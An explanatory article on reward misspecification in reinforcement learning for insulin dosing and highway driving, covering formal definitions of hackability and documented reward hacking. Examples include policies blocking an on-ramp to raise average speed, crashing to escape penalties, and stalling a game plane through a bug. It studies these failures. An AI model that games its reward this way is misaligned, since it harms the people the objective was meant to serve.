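# Reward misspecification in insulin dosing, highway driving and other safety-critical control

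## How insulin dosing and highway driving become problems of reward

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. A designer writes a formula, called the reward function, that scores each step of the program's behaviour. Over many attempts, training adjusts the program to make the total score as high as possible. The formula is the only description of the goal used in training, so training ignores anything the designer left out of it. Reward misspecification occurs when the behaviour that scores best on the formula is not the behaviour the designer wanted.

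Reward misspecification is most serious in safety-critical control, where a program sets the dose of a drug or the acceleration of a car. Much of the research on it uses two tasks: dosing insulin for a person with type 1 diabetes, and controlling a few cars on a highway where other cars are merging. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) set up both tasks, along with a pandemic simulation and an Atari game, and later studies have reused its versions. Both tasks run entirely in simulators.

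### Insulin, glucose and delay

Insulin is the hormone that lowers glucose, a sugar, in the blood. In type 1 diabetes, the immune system destroys the pancreatic cells that make insulin, so the patient has to take it for life. About 9.5 million people have the disease, according to *GUIDE* (Khamesian, Balaji and colleagues, 2026). The usual aim is to keep glucose between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), and doctors summarise how well a patient is doing by the time in range, the share of readings between those two values.

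Low and high glucose are dangerous in different ways. Too much insulin causes hypoglycaemia, or low glucose, which can lead to coma or death. Too little causes hyperglycaemia, or high glucose, which usually does harm through chronic complications that build up over years. Fox, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control*, add that hypoglycaemia can develop quickly when a large dose is given without a meal. A severe shortage of insulin can also cause an emergency, diabetic ketoacidosis, but on an ordinary day an overdose is the greater danger.

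Many patients now wear an insulin pump and a continuous glucose monitor, a sensor under the skin that typically gives a reading every five minutes. A control algorithm can use these readings to set the pump, and engineers call the combination an artificial pancreas or a closed-loop system. Two delays make glucose hard to control. The sensor measures glucose in the fluid between cells, which lags behind blood glucose when levels change fast. Rapid-acting insulin also takes 10 to 15 minutes to begin working and peaks only after one to two hours (Al-Dhaleai, Khan and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery*). A controller that waits for glucose to rise after dinner therefore responds too late. If it then delivers too much insulin, stopping the pump does not remove what is already in the body.

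### One dosing step

Suppose a simulated patient has just eaten and the controller has received no notice of the meal. In the task Fox and colleagues built, the controller receives 48 glucose readings and 48 insulin doses from the last four hours, one of each every five minutes. These 96 numbers are the *state*, the information used to choose the next dose. Strictly, they are only an observation, because the sensor adds noise and the simulator tracks the patient's body with 13 variables that the controller does not receive. The *action* is the amount of insulin to give now. The *policy* is the rule that turns states into actions, in this case a neural network.

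Once the policy has chosen a dose, the simulator computes how the patient's body responds to the insulin and any carbohydrate eaten over the next five minutes, and produces a new glucose reading. The reward function turns that reading into a number, the *reward*. Fox and colleagues used the negative of a medical risk score, so the reward is never positive and falls more steeply for low glucose than for high. This step repeats 288 times a day.

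A complete run of such steps is a *trajectory*, and the number of steps in it is the *horizon*. In the glucose task as Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, describe it, the horizon is 5,760 steps, which comes to twenty days. The *return* is the sum of the rewards along the way, usually with later ones shrunk by a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1:

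return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With γ = 0.99, the value Fox and colleagues chose, a reward twelve steps (one hour) ahead counts for about 89 per cent of its full value. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return, so a dose that looks poor over the next five minutes can still be the right one if it leads to good enough readings later. The method appeals to people who work on insulin because almost none of a dose's effect shows up in the next reading.

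Some of the safety in this design comes from how the policy's output is converted into a dose, rather than from the reward. Fox and colleagues scaled the output to each patient, so that the most it can deliver in five minutes is roughly a normal dose for a meal, and they made half of the output range mean "no insulin". A designer can rule out some bad behaviour this way without penalising it in the reward.

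### One driving step

The highway task has the same parts. Cars travel along a straight road while others try to join from an on-ramp. Most of the cars are simulated human drivers that follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula under which each car drives as fast as it can but tends to brake when it gets too close to the car in front. The policy controls the remaining few. It receives the position and speed of each car it controls and of the cars directly ahead and behind, and it sets an acceleration for each car it controls. The policy takes 50 numbers as input and outputs 10, over a horizon of 300 steps (Hatgis-Kessell et al.).

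One reward that Pan and colleagues tested is the average speed of all the cars in the simulation at each step, which is a natural way to put "keep the traffic moving" into a formula. The average includes the many cars that the policy does not control, so the policy can raise it by driving well or by changing what the other drivers are able to do.

In the insulin dosing task, one patient's body responds to the policy over hours, while in the highway driving task many drivers respond quickly. Because the effects on the highway are spread over many drivers, a gain for most of them can hide a loss for a few.

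Each task also has a base policy, a known and acceptable way of behaving to which a trained policy can be compared. In *Correlated Proxies* (2024), Cassidy Laidlaw, Shivam Singhal and Anca Dragan trained one network to imitate the Intelligent Driver Model and another to imitate a conventional insulin controller tuned for the simulator, and used these as their base policies.

### What the simulators leave out

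Most reinforcement-learning work on insulin uses the UVA/Padova simulator or an open-source version of it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved the original, but that approval does not cover policies trained in it. The simulator models the body as connected compartments in which the liver produces glucose, the gut absorbs it from food, and administered insulin lowers it. The open-source version that Fox and colleagues used has 30 virtual patients, split evenly among children, adolescents and adults.

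In their set-up, the only external inputs to the virtual body are insulin and grams of carbohydrate. Real glucose also responds to exercise, illness and stress. Al-Dhaleai and colleagues point out that the fat and protein in a meal matter too, because they can delay and prolong the rise in glucose. A program draws the number, size and timing of the virtual meals at random. Khamesian and colleagues object that virtual subjects do not capture the full variability of real patients' behaviour, and they built an alternative simulator by training a glucose predictor on the records of 25 people with type 1 diabetes. However, they optimistically assume that the patient follows every recommendation.

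The highway task runs in Flow, a research framework built on the widely used traffic simulator SUMO. The policy receives positions and speeds as numbers, so it never has to recognise a car through a camera in the rain. The simulated drivers follow a simplified car-following model, which doesn't represent someone looking down at a phone or waving another driver in. Some other driving studies use highway-env, a lighter open-source package in which the policy typically picks from five commands (change lane left, change lane right, speed up, slow down or carry on) and the surrounding cars also follow simple rules.

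Despite these omissions, a policy that exploits its reward in a simulator is good evidence that the reward formula is flawed, because a designer might use the same formula elsewhere. Good behavior in a simulator is much weaker evidence that the formula is sound, since the simulator may be unable to produce the situation that would expose a flaw.

### What pumps run today

Automated insulin pumps are an established treatment, and their algorithms come from conventional control engineering. *Automated insulin delivery in older adults with type 1 diabetes* (Galeano, Mobilia and colleagues, 2026) sorts the commercial systems into three main classes, none of which is reinforcement learning.

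- Model predictive control uses a mathematical model of the patient to forecast glucose and picks the dose that should keep it near the target. CamAPS FX, Omnipod 5, DBLG1 and Control-IQ work this way.
- Proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control reacts to the present error, the accumulated past error and the speed of change. The MiniMed 780G uses it.
- Fuzzy logic encodes clinicians' rules of thumb, as in the MD-Logic system.

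In 2020 Fox and colleagues described PID as the most common basis for commercial products, but most current systems use predictive control, often with fixed safety rules around it. Some human evidence favours the change. In a randomised crossover study that Al-Dhaleai and colleagues cite, patients spent 74.4 per cent of the time in range under personalised predictive control and 63.7 per cent under PID.

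Several pumps adapt to their users. The 2025 review *Closed-loop therapy* describes how Omnipod 5 recalculates its background insulin rate from recent daily totals and how CamAPS FX estimates the patient's sensitivity to insulin. Both adjust the settings of a controller that engineers designed, rather than training a policy from scratch on a reward. Predictive control also has an objective that someone wrote, and that objective can be badly chosen. But current systems mostly forecast only 30 to 60 minutes ahead, which leaves less room for strange long-range strategies than a twenty-day return does.

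The case for learned controllers is that existing systems leave many people short of their glucose targets. Khamesian and colleagues put the figure at about 30 per cent even among patients who use automated delivery. In a simulation of 30 virtual patients, Fox and colleagues reported that total time with low glucose fell from 4,610 days under a conventional controller to 6 days under a learned policy. Yet learned controllers are hard to inspect. *Interpretable Language Model for Closed-Loop Type 1 Diabetes Control* (2026) identifies this as a key barrier to clinical trust, since a neural policy may recommend a dose without showing how the glucose trend, the meal or the insulin already in the body affected it.

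### Trials in people

The clearest test of reinforcement learning on patients is a small trial in type 2 diabetes, in which the body still makes some insulin but responds to it poorly. *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* (2023) reports the trial, which tested a system called RL-DITR in 16 patients. Their mean daily glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L (about 200 to 155 mg/dL), and none had a severe episode of low glucose. The trial had no comparison group, so it is impossible to say how much of the fall was due to the policy.

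A later randomised trial provides much stronger evidence, though the system it tested is less clearly reinforcement learning. *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* (Ying, Fan and colleagues, 2025) introduces the system only as based on artificial intelligence. For five days, 149 hospital patients with type 2 diabetes were dosed according to either the system's recommendations or the judgement of senior physicians. Time in range was 76.4 per cent with the system and 73.6 per cent with the physicians, which met the trial's standard for being no worse. Doctors reviewed each recommendation on their morning round and adopted 752 of 760. The trial was a far less demanding setting than the simulated task, where the policy doses 288 times a day without human review.

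There is even less evidence for type 1 diabetes. In *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues (2026) searched for randomised trials up to July 2026 and found seven, five of them in type 1 diabetes. They describe none of the five as reinforcement learning. Two of the five tested neural networks that replace an existing predictive controller. One network learned from about 4.5 million simulated days of the controller's decisions, and in a short hotel-based trial it kept patients' glucose in range about as well as the controller did (86 per cent of the time against 87). A network trained to copy a controller takes on the controller's objective and has no reward of its own to exploit.

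Studies on patient records fall between simulation and trials. *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery*, from 2025, describes a policy trained on the records of 5,228 surgical patients. On another 920 patients, the policy's mean estimated reward was 0.0, against −1.29 for their clinicians. The gap was smaller on 649 patients from outside the original data, at −0.63 against −1.02. These figures estimate what would have happened, and they are measured in units of the reward. The clinicians were not trying to maximise that reward, so whether their lower score means worse care depends on how well the reward formula captures good care.

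## What it means for a reward to be misspecified

One way to check whether a reward formula captures good care, or good driving, is to compare two policies. Suppose a designer trains one policy on the formula in use, called the proxy reward, and another on the true reward, meaning the objective the designer really cares about. Suppose also that training works perfectly, so that each policy is the best possible one for its own formula. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues call the proxy misspecified if the policy trained on it earns less true reward than the policy trained on the true reward. In symbols:

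J_true(π*_proxy) < J_true(π*_true)

The letter π (pi) stands for a policy, and a star marks the best policy for the reward whose name follows the star. J_true(π) is the expected return of policy π under the true reward.

By this definition, two formulas can give different numbers at every step without any misspecification. For instance, doubling every reward doesn't change which policy is best. A proxy can also be misspecified even if it agrees with the true reward almost everywhere, if the two disagree in the situations that the proxy's best policy leads to.

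Outside an experiment, nobody can calculate the true reward, because it exists only as the designer's intention. In simulator experiments, researchers write a second formula, separate from the one used for training, and treat it as the true reward. Every simulator result about misspecification is therefore relative to that second formula, which may also be flawed.

### Three kinds of error

Pan and colleagues sort misspecified rewards into three kinds, and later work such as *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) uses the same three.

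A proxy is misweighted when it contains the right quantities but gives them the wrong relative importance. A traffic designer might want short journeys, and gentle acceleration to limit carbon emissions, but set the penalty on acceleration too low. In insulin dosing, a designer might combine the patient's health with the cost of treatment and give cost far too much weight. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used such a glucose proxy, and the policy that maximises it saves money at the expense of the simulated patient's health.

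In an ontological error, the proxy reward and the true reward use different quantities to capture the same idea. Average speed and average travel time both seem to measure congestion, yet rewarding speed on the simulated highway led the policy to block the on-ramp. For insulin, Pan and colleagues trained a policy to reduce the medical risk from a patient's glucose levels, while their true reward was based on the expected cost of treatment, including hospital visits. Someone could judge a treatment plan by either quantity.

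A scope error means that the proxy measures the right quantity over too small a region or too short a time. Pan and colleagues give the example of a city that monitors traffic speed only on its highways and so pushes congestion onto local streets. They don't describe a scope error for insulin, but one would occur if the reward counted glucose readings only between 7 a.m. and 11 p.m. A policy could give a large dose at 10 p.m. to bring down the glucose from a late snack. The last readings of the evening would improve, and any dangerous low would come after midnight, when readings don't count.

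The kinds are useful because they suggest different repairs: changing a weight, measuring something else, or measuring over a wider range. But they overlap. In the pandemic simulation, Pan and colleagues class a proxy that ignores political cost as ontological, though it could equally be a misweighting with a weight of zero. In their traffic example of a scope error, the proxy measures speed near the merge while the objective is travel time, so the quantity differs as well as the region.

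One study tested nine proxies in simulators and an Atari game, and five of them lowered the true reward. Those five were one of the four misweightings, three of the four ontological errors and the only scope error. Nine hand-made examples are too few to show that misweighting is mild, and the count depends on how hard the policy is trained. The study's summary, which mainly reflects tests with networks of different sizes, counts one Atari misweighting as harmless. But with longer training on that proxy, the true reward fell after an early period in which the two rewards moved together.

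### Could any improvement do harm?

The definition of misspecification compares only the best policies, and real training may never find them. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask a broader question: is there any way to improve a policy on the proxy that makes it worse on the true reward? They call a proxy and a true reward *hackable* if some set of policies Π contains two policies, π and π′, for which

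J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

J_proxy is the expected return under the proxy. Switching from policy π to policy π′ could raise J_proxy while lowering the true return. If the policy set Π contains no such pair, the two rewards are *unhackable*. An unhackable proxy can give equal returns to policies whose true returns differ, as long as it never ranks two policies in the opposite order from the true reward.

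In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy that gives 1 point each for the attic and bedroom and nothing for the kitchen is unhackable. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores 1 on the proxy and 1 in truth, while cleaning the other two rooms scores 0 on the proxy and 2 in truth. Omitting rooms from the proxy is safe here only if the omitted rooms together are worth no more than any single room it includes.

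When policies can vary continuously, few proxy rewards rule out a policy change that raises the proxy return while lowering the true return. A policy's return is the sum, over all combinations of state and action, of the reward multiplied by how often the policy visits that combination, with later visits counting for less. A reward function therefore acts like a direction in a space of visit counts, and a policy further along that direction has a higher return. If two rewards point in different directions and policies can move freely, some small change to a policy will increase the return under one and decrease it under the other.

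Skalse and colleagues prove that if a set of policies can vary in every direction, two rewards are unhackable on that set only if they rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. The result still holds for policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy, because those policies can also vary in every direction.

Skalse and colleagues show that when the set of policies is finite, a proxy can rank them differently from the true reward and still be unhackable. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a small condition that the original theorem lacked, that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one straight line. This result might help an engineer choosing among a dozen fixed pump settings, but it is of little help to one training a neural network, whose behaviour can shift by tiny amounts in any situation.

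Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict". It counts a policy with a low proxy return and a high true return as evidence of hackability, even when training would be very unlikely to find that policy. They also stress that a hackable proxy will not necessarily be hacked.

### Measuring against a base policy

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan think the requirement is far too restrictive to describe the proxies that people use. They want a definition that excludes rewards that were never reasonable attempts, such as the true reward with its sign reversed. It should also set a threshold for hacking, since a mediocre policy has not necessarily hacked anything. They use a base policy, such as ordinary human driving or a conventional insulin controller, for both purposes.

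A formula counts as a proxy, on their account, if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward across the states and actions that the base policy visits:

r = E_base[ (R_proxy(s,a) − J_proxy(π_base)) / σ_proxy × (R_true(s,a) − J_true(π_base)) / σ_true ] > 0

R_proxy(s,a) and R_true(s,a) are the proxy and true rewards for taking action a in state s. E_base is the average over the base policy's occupancy measure, which records how often the policy visits each state-action pair. J is scaled here to be an average reward per step, so each bracket shows how far a reward is above or below its average. Dividing by the standard deviation, σ, puts both rewards on the same scale. The correlation is positive if state-action pairs with above-average proxy reward also tend to have above-average true reward.

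Such a proxy is hackable if optimising it ends below the base policy:

J_true(π) < J_true(π_base) for some policy π that maximises J_proxy

The definitions can conflict, as this invented example shows. A controller chooses one dose after one meal, and nothing later matters. The last two columns show how often each of two possible base policies picks each dose.

| Dose | Proxy reward | True reward | Timid base policy | Skilled base policy |
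|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0 | 0 | 50% | 10% |
| Medium | 8 | 10 | 25% | 80% |
| Large | 10 | 8 | 25% | 10% |

The policy that maximizes the proxy reward always gives the large dose and earns a true reward of 8, whereas always giving the medium dose earns the maximum true reward of 10. The proxy is therefore misspecified. It is also hackable by Skalse and colleagues' definition, because switching from the medium dose to the large one raises the proxy reward from 8 to 10 but lowers the true reward from 10 to 8.

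Under the definition in *Correlated Proxies*, whether the proxy is hackable depends on the base policy. The timid base policy earns an average true reward of 0.25 × 10 + 0.25 × 8 = 4.5, and the correlation between the proxy and true rewards is about 0.95. Optimising the proxy raises the true reward from 4.5 to 8, so the proxy is not hackable. The skilled base policy earns 0.8 × 10 + 0.1 × 8 = 8.8, with a correlation of about 0.91. Optimising the same proxy lowers the true reward from 8.8 to 8, so the proxy is hackable for this base policy.

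The two accounts are similar despite the dispute between them. If the best proxy policy beats the base policy on the proxy but loses to it on the true reward, the two policies are the kind of pair Skalse and colleagues look for. Apart from ties, the newer definition therefore applies the older test to one particular pair. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues likewise apply the older definition to a set containing only a trained policy and a reference policy.

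*Correlated Proxies* tests its definition on five tasks, including the traffic and glucose simulators. In all five, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy, and optimising the proxy lowered the true reward below the base policy's level. This is good evidence that the definition covers familiar cases of reward hacking, but weaker evidence that it excludes harmless proxies, since the tasks were already known for reward hacking.

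The correlation also depends on which policy generates the data. Average speed correlates positively with short travel times when the data come from a policy that imitates human drivers. Pan and colleagues reported a negative correlation for the same substitution of average speed for travel time. They measured it over 30 runs of their own policies, taken from early in training and from the point where the proxy reward was highest.

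For safety-critical control, the older definition is too strict to help much in choosing between proxies, since nearly all of them fail it. The newer one can distinguish between them, but it can reassure a designer too easily. The standard a policy has to meet may be low, as the timid example shows. The correlation also depends little on situations that the base policy rarely visits, and a competent insulin controller rarely visits severe lows. The correlation could therefore be high even if the reward is badly wrong for the most dangerous readings.

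### Failures that look similar

A trained policy can behave badly for reasons other than a bad reward. The simplest is poor optimisation, where training fails to find a policy that scores well on the reward it was given. The proxy return helps distinguish this from reward hacking, because a policy that has hacked its reward scores well on the proxy, while a badly trained one usually scores poorly on both the proxy and the true reward.

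A stronger check is to train another policy directly on the true reward. In the glucose simulator, *Correlated Proxies* reports median true returns, in thousands, of −72.6 for the base policy, −599.0 for policies trained on the proxy and −43.4 for policies trained on the true reward, where closer to zero is better. Training could evidently find good policies in that simulator, so the proxy reward is the likely cause of the −599.0. The check is imperfect because training on the true reward can also fall short. In a small grid world where a robot waters tomatoes, training on the true reward reached a true return of 8.54, while training on a flawed proxy with a penalty for straying from the base policy reached 9.17.

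Poor optimisation can also hide a bad reward. On the simulated highway, small networks rewarded for average speed merged acceptably, and only larger ones learned the blocking strategy. A designer who trained only small networks would have had no reason to suspect the reward.

Dangerous exploration is harm done while the policy is still learning. An untrained policy may try a huge overdose even if the reward penalises overdoses perfectly. This is harmless in a simulator but could be fatal to a real patient, and no improvement to the reward formula would prevent the first attempt. Good training under a correct reward should make such errors rarer, whereas reward hacking can get worse as training improves.

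A legitimate trade-off is harder to separate from reward hacking, because the distinction depends on what the designer wants. More insulin may cost more but also reduce a patient's risk from high glucose. If the patient would accept the extra cost, a policy that accepts it isn't hacking the reward. Pan and colleagues treat cost as the true reward in their glucose task and health risk as the proxy, while *Correlated Proxies* treats health as the true reward and uses a proxy that favours low cost. A policy that spends freely to protect health could therefore count as a failure in one study and a success in the other. Calling such a policy misaligned requires first deciding whose priorities the true reward represents.

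The remaining possibility is that the reward is right and the simulator is wrong. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calls this *model exploitation* and defines it by holding the reward fixed and changing the world. Let T be the simulator's rule for what happens after each action, and T′ the rule in reality. The two are exploitable if there are policies π and π′ for which

J_T(π) > J_T(π′) and J_T′(π′) > J_T′(π)

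The subscript now shows which world produces the return. Suppose a glucose simulator doesn't include exercise. A policy might earn an excellent return there with doses that would cause a dangerous low in a person who goes running. A formula that penalises lows correctly would score that outcome badly, but the simulator never produces it during training.

### The stalled plane in Riverraid

Pan and colleagues describe a borderline case between a bad reward and a bad simulator. In the Atari game Riverraid, a plane flies along a river and earns points by destroying enemies and passing checkpoints. They took the game score as the true reward, but their proxy rewarded long survival and few shots, which they called a "pacifist run". Using this proxy mostly did no harm. Larger networks steered better, survived longer and passed more checkpoints, so their scores rose even though they fired less.

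Some of the agents, however, used a bug that halts the plane at the start of the level. The game keeps running, and the pacifist reward accumulates.

Poor optimisation cannot explain this, since the stalled plane does very well on the proxy. The behaviour also fits Skalse and colleagues' definition of hackability. A plane that stays put and holds its fire should score almost nothing in the game, so it would get a higher proxy reward but a lower true reward than a plane that passes a few checkpoints and then crashes. The result under *Correlated Proxies* depends on the base policy, which Pan and colleagues did not specify for this game. The stalled plane would get a lower true reward than any ordinary player.

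The stalling also looks like model exploitation. If a programmer fixed the bug and kept the pacifist reward, the agent could not stall, and judging by the other agents, the reward would then work tolerably well. If the programmer instead kept the bug and rewarded the game score, stalling would no longer increase the agent's reward. Either change removes the problem, so we cannot tell from the behaviour alone whether the bug or the reward was at fault.

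Researchers differ on whether to classify exploiting a bug in the environment as reward hacking. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) includes it among six categories of reward hacking, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also give an agent that exploits a bug as an example. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* distinguishes model exploitation from reward hacking, but proves that any case of the first can be rewritten as a case of the second, though not always the reverse. The proof constructs a second reward to fit the two policies. That reward need not resemble anything a designer wants, so the theorem doesn't show that the original reward formula was at fault.

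For insulin dosing and driving, a practical way to tell a fault in the reward from a fault in the simulator is to check whether the exploit could happen in the real world. Real cars can block an on-ramp, so a policy that learns to do this has exposed a fault in the reward. If a policy instead relied on a virtual patient surviving an impossible glucose level, the simulator would need fixing first. Penalizing that one exploit would leave the false physiology in place, and the policy could exploit it in another way.

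## Average speed in place of travel time on a highway

The policy that blocks an on-ramp came out of a simulated merge in which Pan and colleagues judged policies by mean travel time but trained them on the mean speed of all n cars:

proxy reward = (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ) / n

On an open road the two objectives agree, since a car that covers a fixed distance faster arrives sooner.

Researchers trained many networks to control cars using average speed as the reward, varying the number and width of the layers. The smaller networks merged their cars onto the highway, slightly slowing the cars already there, while the larger ones stopped their cars on the ramp and blocked it. Highway cars greatly outnumber ramp cars and no longer had to brake for merging traffic, so the average speed rose. The average travel time also rose, because the people in the stopped cars were stuck.

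### Why stopping a car costs so little

Suppose there are 20 cars near a merge, two of them on the ramp. If those two join the highway, everyone drives at 20 metres per second, so the average speed is 20. If they stop on the ramp, the other 18 can drive at 25, and the average is (18 × 25 + 2 × 0) / 20 = 22.5. The reward is an eighth higher in the second case, even though the two drivers on the ramp never reach their destinations.

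If every car has one kilometre to travel, each journey takes 50 seconds with merging. With blocking, 18 journeys take 40 seconds and two never end. If the simulation stops after 300 seconds and records each stranded car's journey time as 300 seconds, the mean journey time is 66 seconds. If it runs for 600 seconds and records those journeys as 600 seconds, the mean is 96 seconds.

A stopped car can lower the average speed by no more than its own speed divided by the number of cars, but its travel time has no upper limit. With 20 cars travelling at 20 metres per second, each stopped car lowers the average by 1 metre per second. Stopping two cars therefore raises the average speed if the other 18 go more than a ninth faster. If stopping one car is enough to clear the road, the other 19 need to go only about 5 per cent faster.

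### Larger networks and a sudden switch

Pan and colleagues call the change from merging to blocking a phase transition, meaning that past some threshold of capability, a policy behaves differently and the true reward drops sharply. They varied the number of network parameters by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the task. For the average-speed proxy, the network they picked as a trustworthy example had one hidden layer of four units.

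They tested four proxies in traffic. Some tests used the merge, and others used a bottleneck where four lanes narrow to two and then to one. The tests had one to four controlled cars among 10 to 20 simulated human drivers.

| Traffic proxy | Did the true reward fall? | Was the change sudden? |
|---|---|---|
| Penalises acceleration too little | No | No |
| Penalises lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
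| Rewards average speed instead of short travel time | Yes | Yes |
| Measures speed only near the merge | Yes | Yes |

Policies trained on a bad proxy did not always behave badly. To test detectors for misbehaving policies, one of the researchers labelled a set of policies by their true reward and left out ambiguous cases. Of 23 policies trained on average speed, 7 were labelled problematic.

The same labels cast some doubt on the one harmless proxy in the table. Seven of the ten policies trained on a misweighted reward at the merge were labelled problematic. That reward is probably the one that penalises acceleration too little, since lane changes matter mainly at the bottleneck. The labels compare policies with one another, so "problematic" may only mean worse than the rest. Still, it would be unwise to conclude that misweighting acceleration is safe.

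In another traffic test, they kept network size fixed and varied a different kind of capability, how finely the policy could set a car's acceleration. They did this by rounding each command to the nearest multiple of some step. With finer steps, the true reward fell while the proxy reward stayed roughly constant. This is weaker support for the idea that stronger optimisation causes the harm, because the extra precision did not improve the proxy score.

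The switch is plausibly sudden because the behaviour in between also reduces average speed. A car that drives slowly on the ramp and then merges slowly makes the highway traffic brake harder than a car that merges quickly. A policy halfway between merging and blocking may therefore receive less reward than either, and a small network may never get past that dip. Pan and colleagues did not test this explanation.

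Whatever the cause, a designer who tried steadily larger networks could see good results right up to the switch. Pan and colleagues conclude that extrapolating the visible trend would not catch every case of reward hacking. Their evidence for sudden changes is limited, because three of the four cases were in traffic and a steep but gradual decline can look like a jump when the tested network sizes are far apart.

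The fourth case came from the pandemic simulation. The proxy ignored political cost, and larger networks imposed restrictions before the public could see many infections. A second pandemic proxy, which gave health too little weight, did no harm as networks grew, and neither did the two Atari proxies.

### A replication, and a dispute about correlation

*Correlated Proxies* repeated the merge experiment with a larger network, of four layers with 512 units each. Training started from the policy that imitates human drivers, so the network already knew how to merge. These are the median true returns over five training runs, in thousands, where closer to zero is better:

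| Policy | True return |
|---|---|
| Base policy, imitating human drivers | −2.28 |
| Trained on average speed | −57.38 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 |

Training on the true reward cut losses to less than half the base policy's, so a better policy was possible, but training on average speed raised them to 25 times the base policy's. That ratio is a poor measure of how harmful the policy would be on a real road, because a stranded car keeps adding to the loss for as long as the simulation runs. But training on average speed clearly made the policy worse, and starting from sensible driving did not prevent this.

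*Correlated Proxies* reports a positive correlation between proxy and true reward, whereas the correlation in Pan and colleagues' data is negative. Both results can be right because the two studies sampled different behaviour and compared different units.

Human drivers almost never stop on a ramp for good, so under a policy that imitates them, low speeds mostly mean congestion, which makes journeys longer. But if policies trained on the proxy hold cars back on the ramp more in some runs than in others, the runs where they do this most will have both the fastest highway traffic and the longest journeys.

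The choice of unit can reverse the sign even when the behaviour is the same. *Correlated Proxies* compared individual steps, while Pan and colleagues compared whole runs. Take two invented runs of two steps each:

| | Speed | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Run A, step 1 | 10 | −20 |
| Run A, step 2 | 30 | 0 |
| Run B, step 1 | 11 | −21 |
| Run B, step 2 | 31 | −1 |

Across the four steps, speed and true reward are almost perfectly correlated. Yet run B has the higher total speed (42 against 40) and the lower total true reward (−22 against −20). Training maximises the total over a run, so comparing whole runs is closer to how the policy will be selected. A designer can calculate the step-by-step correlation in advance, but it covers only ordinary driving. Comparing whole runs in advance is harder, because the runs that would reveal the mismatch come from policies that do not exist yet.

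### A hundred cars on Interstate 24

In 2022, researchers put about 100 partly automated cars into ordinary traffic on Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee. *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023) describes this as the largest experiment with automated vehicles on an open highway up to that time. The software controlled only the cars' speed. It was meant to smooth out stop-and-go waves, which form when drivers brake and accelerate in turn, wasting fuel. In an earlier experiment on a circular track with about 20 human drivers, a single automated car dissolved such a wave, which came back when a person took over the pedals.

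In *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening*, Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues (2024) wanted to improve fuel economy across all vehicles, measured as total miles divided by total gallons. Because this figure is known only at the end of a run, a policy would learn slowly from it, so they penalised the fuel burned at each step instead. Over a fixed length of road, these penalties add up exactly to the total fuel burned, whereas rewards for average speed do not add up to travel time.

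Drivers care about more than fuel. Jang and colleagues write that the way to burn the least fuel is "to simply come to a stop". They needed five versions to reach a reward they could use. All the results in this table come from simulation.

| Version | Main change to the reward | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Penalises the controlled car's fuel use and acceleration | Cars crashed, which spared them further penalties, and left large gaps |
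| 2 | Adds one point per step and a penalty for gaps outside set limits | Crashes and large gaps continued, and most policies made fuel economy worse |
| 3 | Counts the fuel of the 24 human-driven cars behind as well | No crashes or stopping; fuel economy up 20 per cent overall, but cars kept the largest gap allowed |
| 4 | Adds a small penalty for the size of the gap | Reasonable gaps; fuel economy up 23 per cent |
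| 5 (used on the road) | Replaces the gap-size penalty with one for straying from a recommended speed | Reasonable gaps; fuel economy up 23 per cent |

With version 2, some policies saved fuel for the controlled car, but traffic as a whole used no less fuel. The reward covered too few vehicles. Version 3 also counted the cars behind in its reward, which probably helped. But it lengthened the horizon and gave the policy the recent speeds of the car ahead as well, so the reward may not explain all of the improvement.

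The reward used on the road was

r = 1 − c₁a² − c₂(v − v_plan)² − c₃Ē − c₄G

Here a is the car's acceleration, v its speed and v_plan the speed recommended by a central planner that monitors traffic further down the road. Ē is the average fuel use of the controlled car and those behind it. G equals 1 if the gap to the car ahead is too small or too large, and 0 otherwise. The constants c₁ to c₄ set the weight of each penalty.

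One policy trained this way still sacrificed travel time, as in the merge problem, but for fuel economy instead of speed. In simulated free-flowing traffic, it raised fuel economy from about 37 to 49 miles per gallon but reduced average speed by 27.5 per cent. Jang and colleagues kept the formula but used that policy only below 60 miles per hour and a second policy above it, which left both speed and fuel economy in free-flowing traffic almost unchanged.

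The researchers also had to choose their fuel model carefully. In a realistic model of a particular car, fuel consumption jumps at each gear change, and an optimiser can exploit those jumps by varying speed in ways that suit only that car. They replaced this model with a smoothed average over many vehicles, under which steady driving uses the least fuel.

On the road, the policy adjusted the speed and following-gap settings of the car's factory-fitted adaptive cruise control, which kept its own safety functions. It did not operate the brakes or throttle directly. *Scaling Up Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Smoothing* (2025), a summary of the Berkeley researchers' own account, puts the energy saving around the controlled cars at 15 to 20 per cent. This evidence from real traffic is encouraging, but it comes from the developers and covers energy use rather than journey times.

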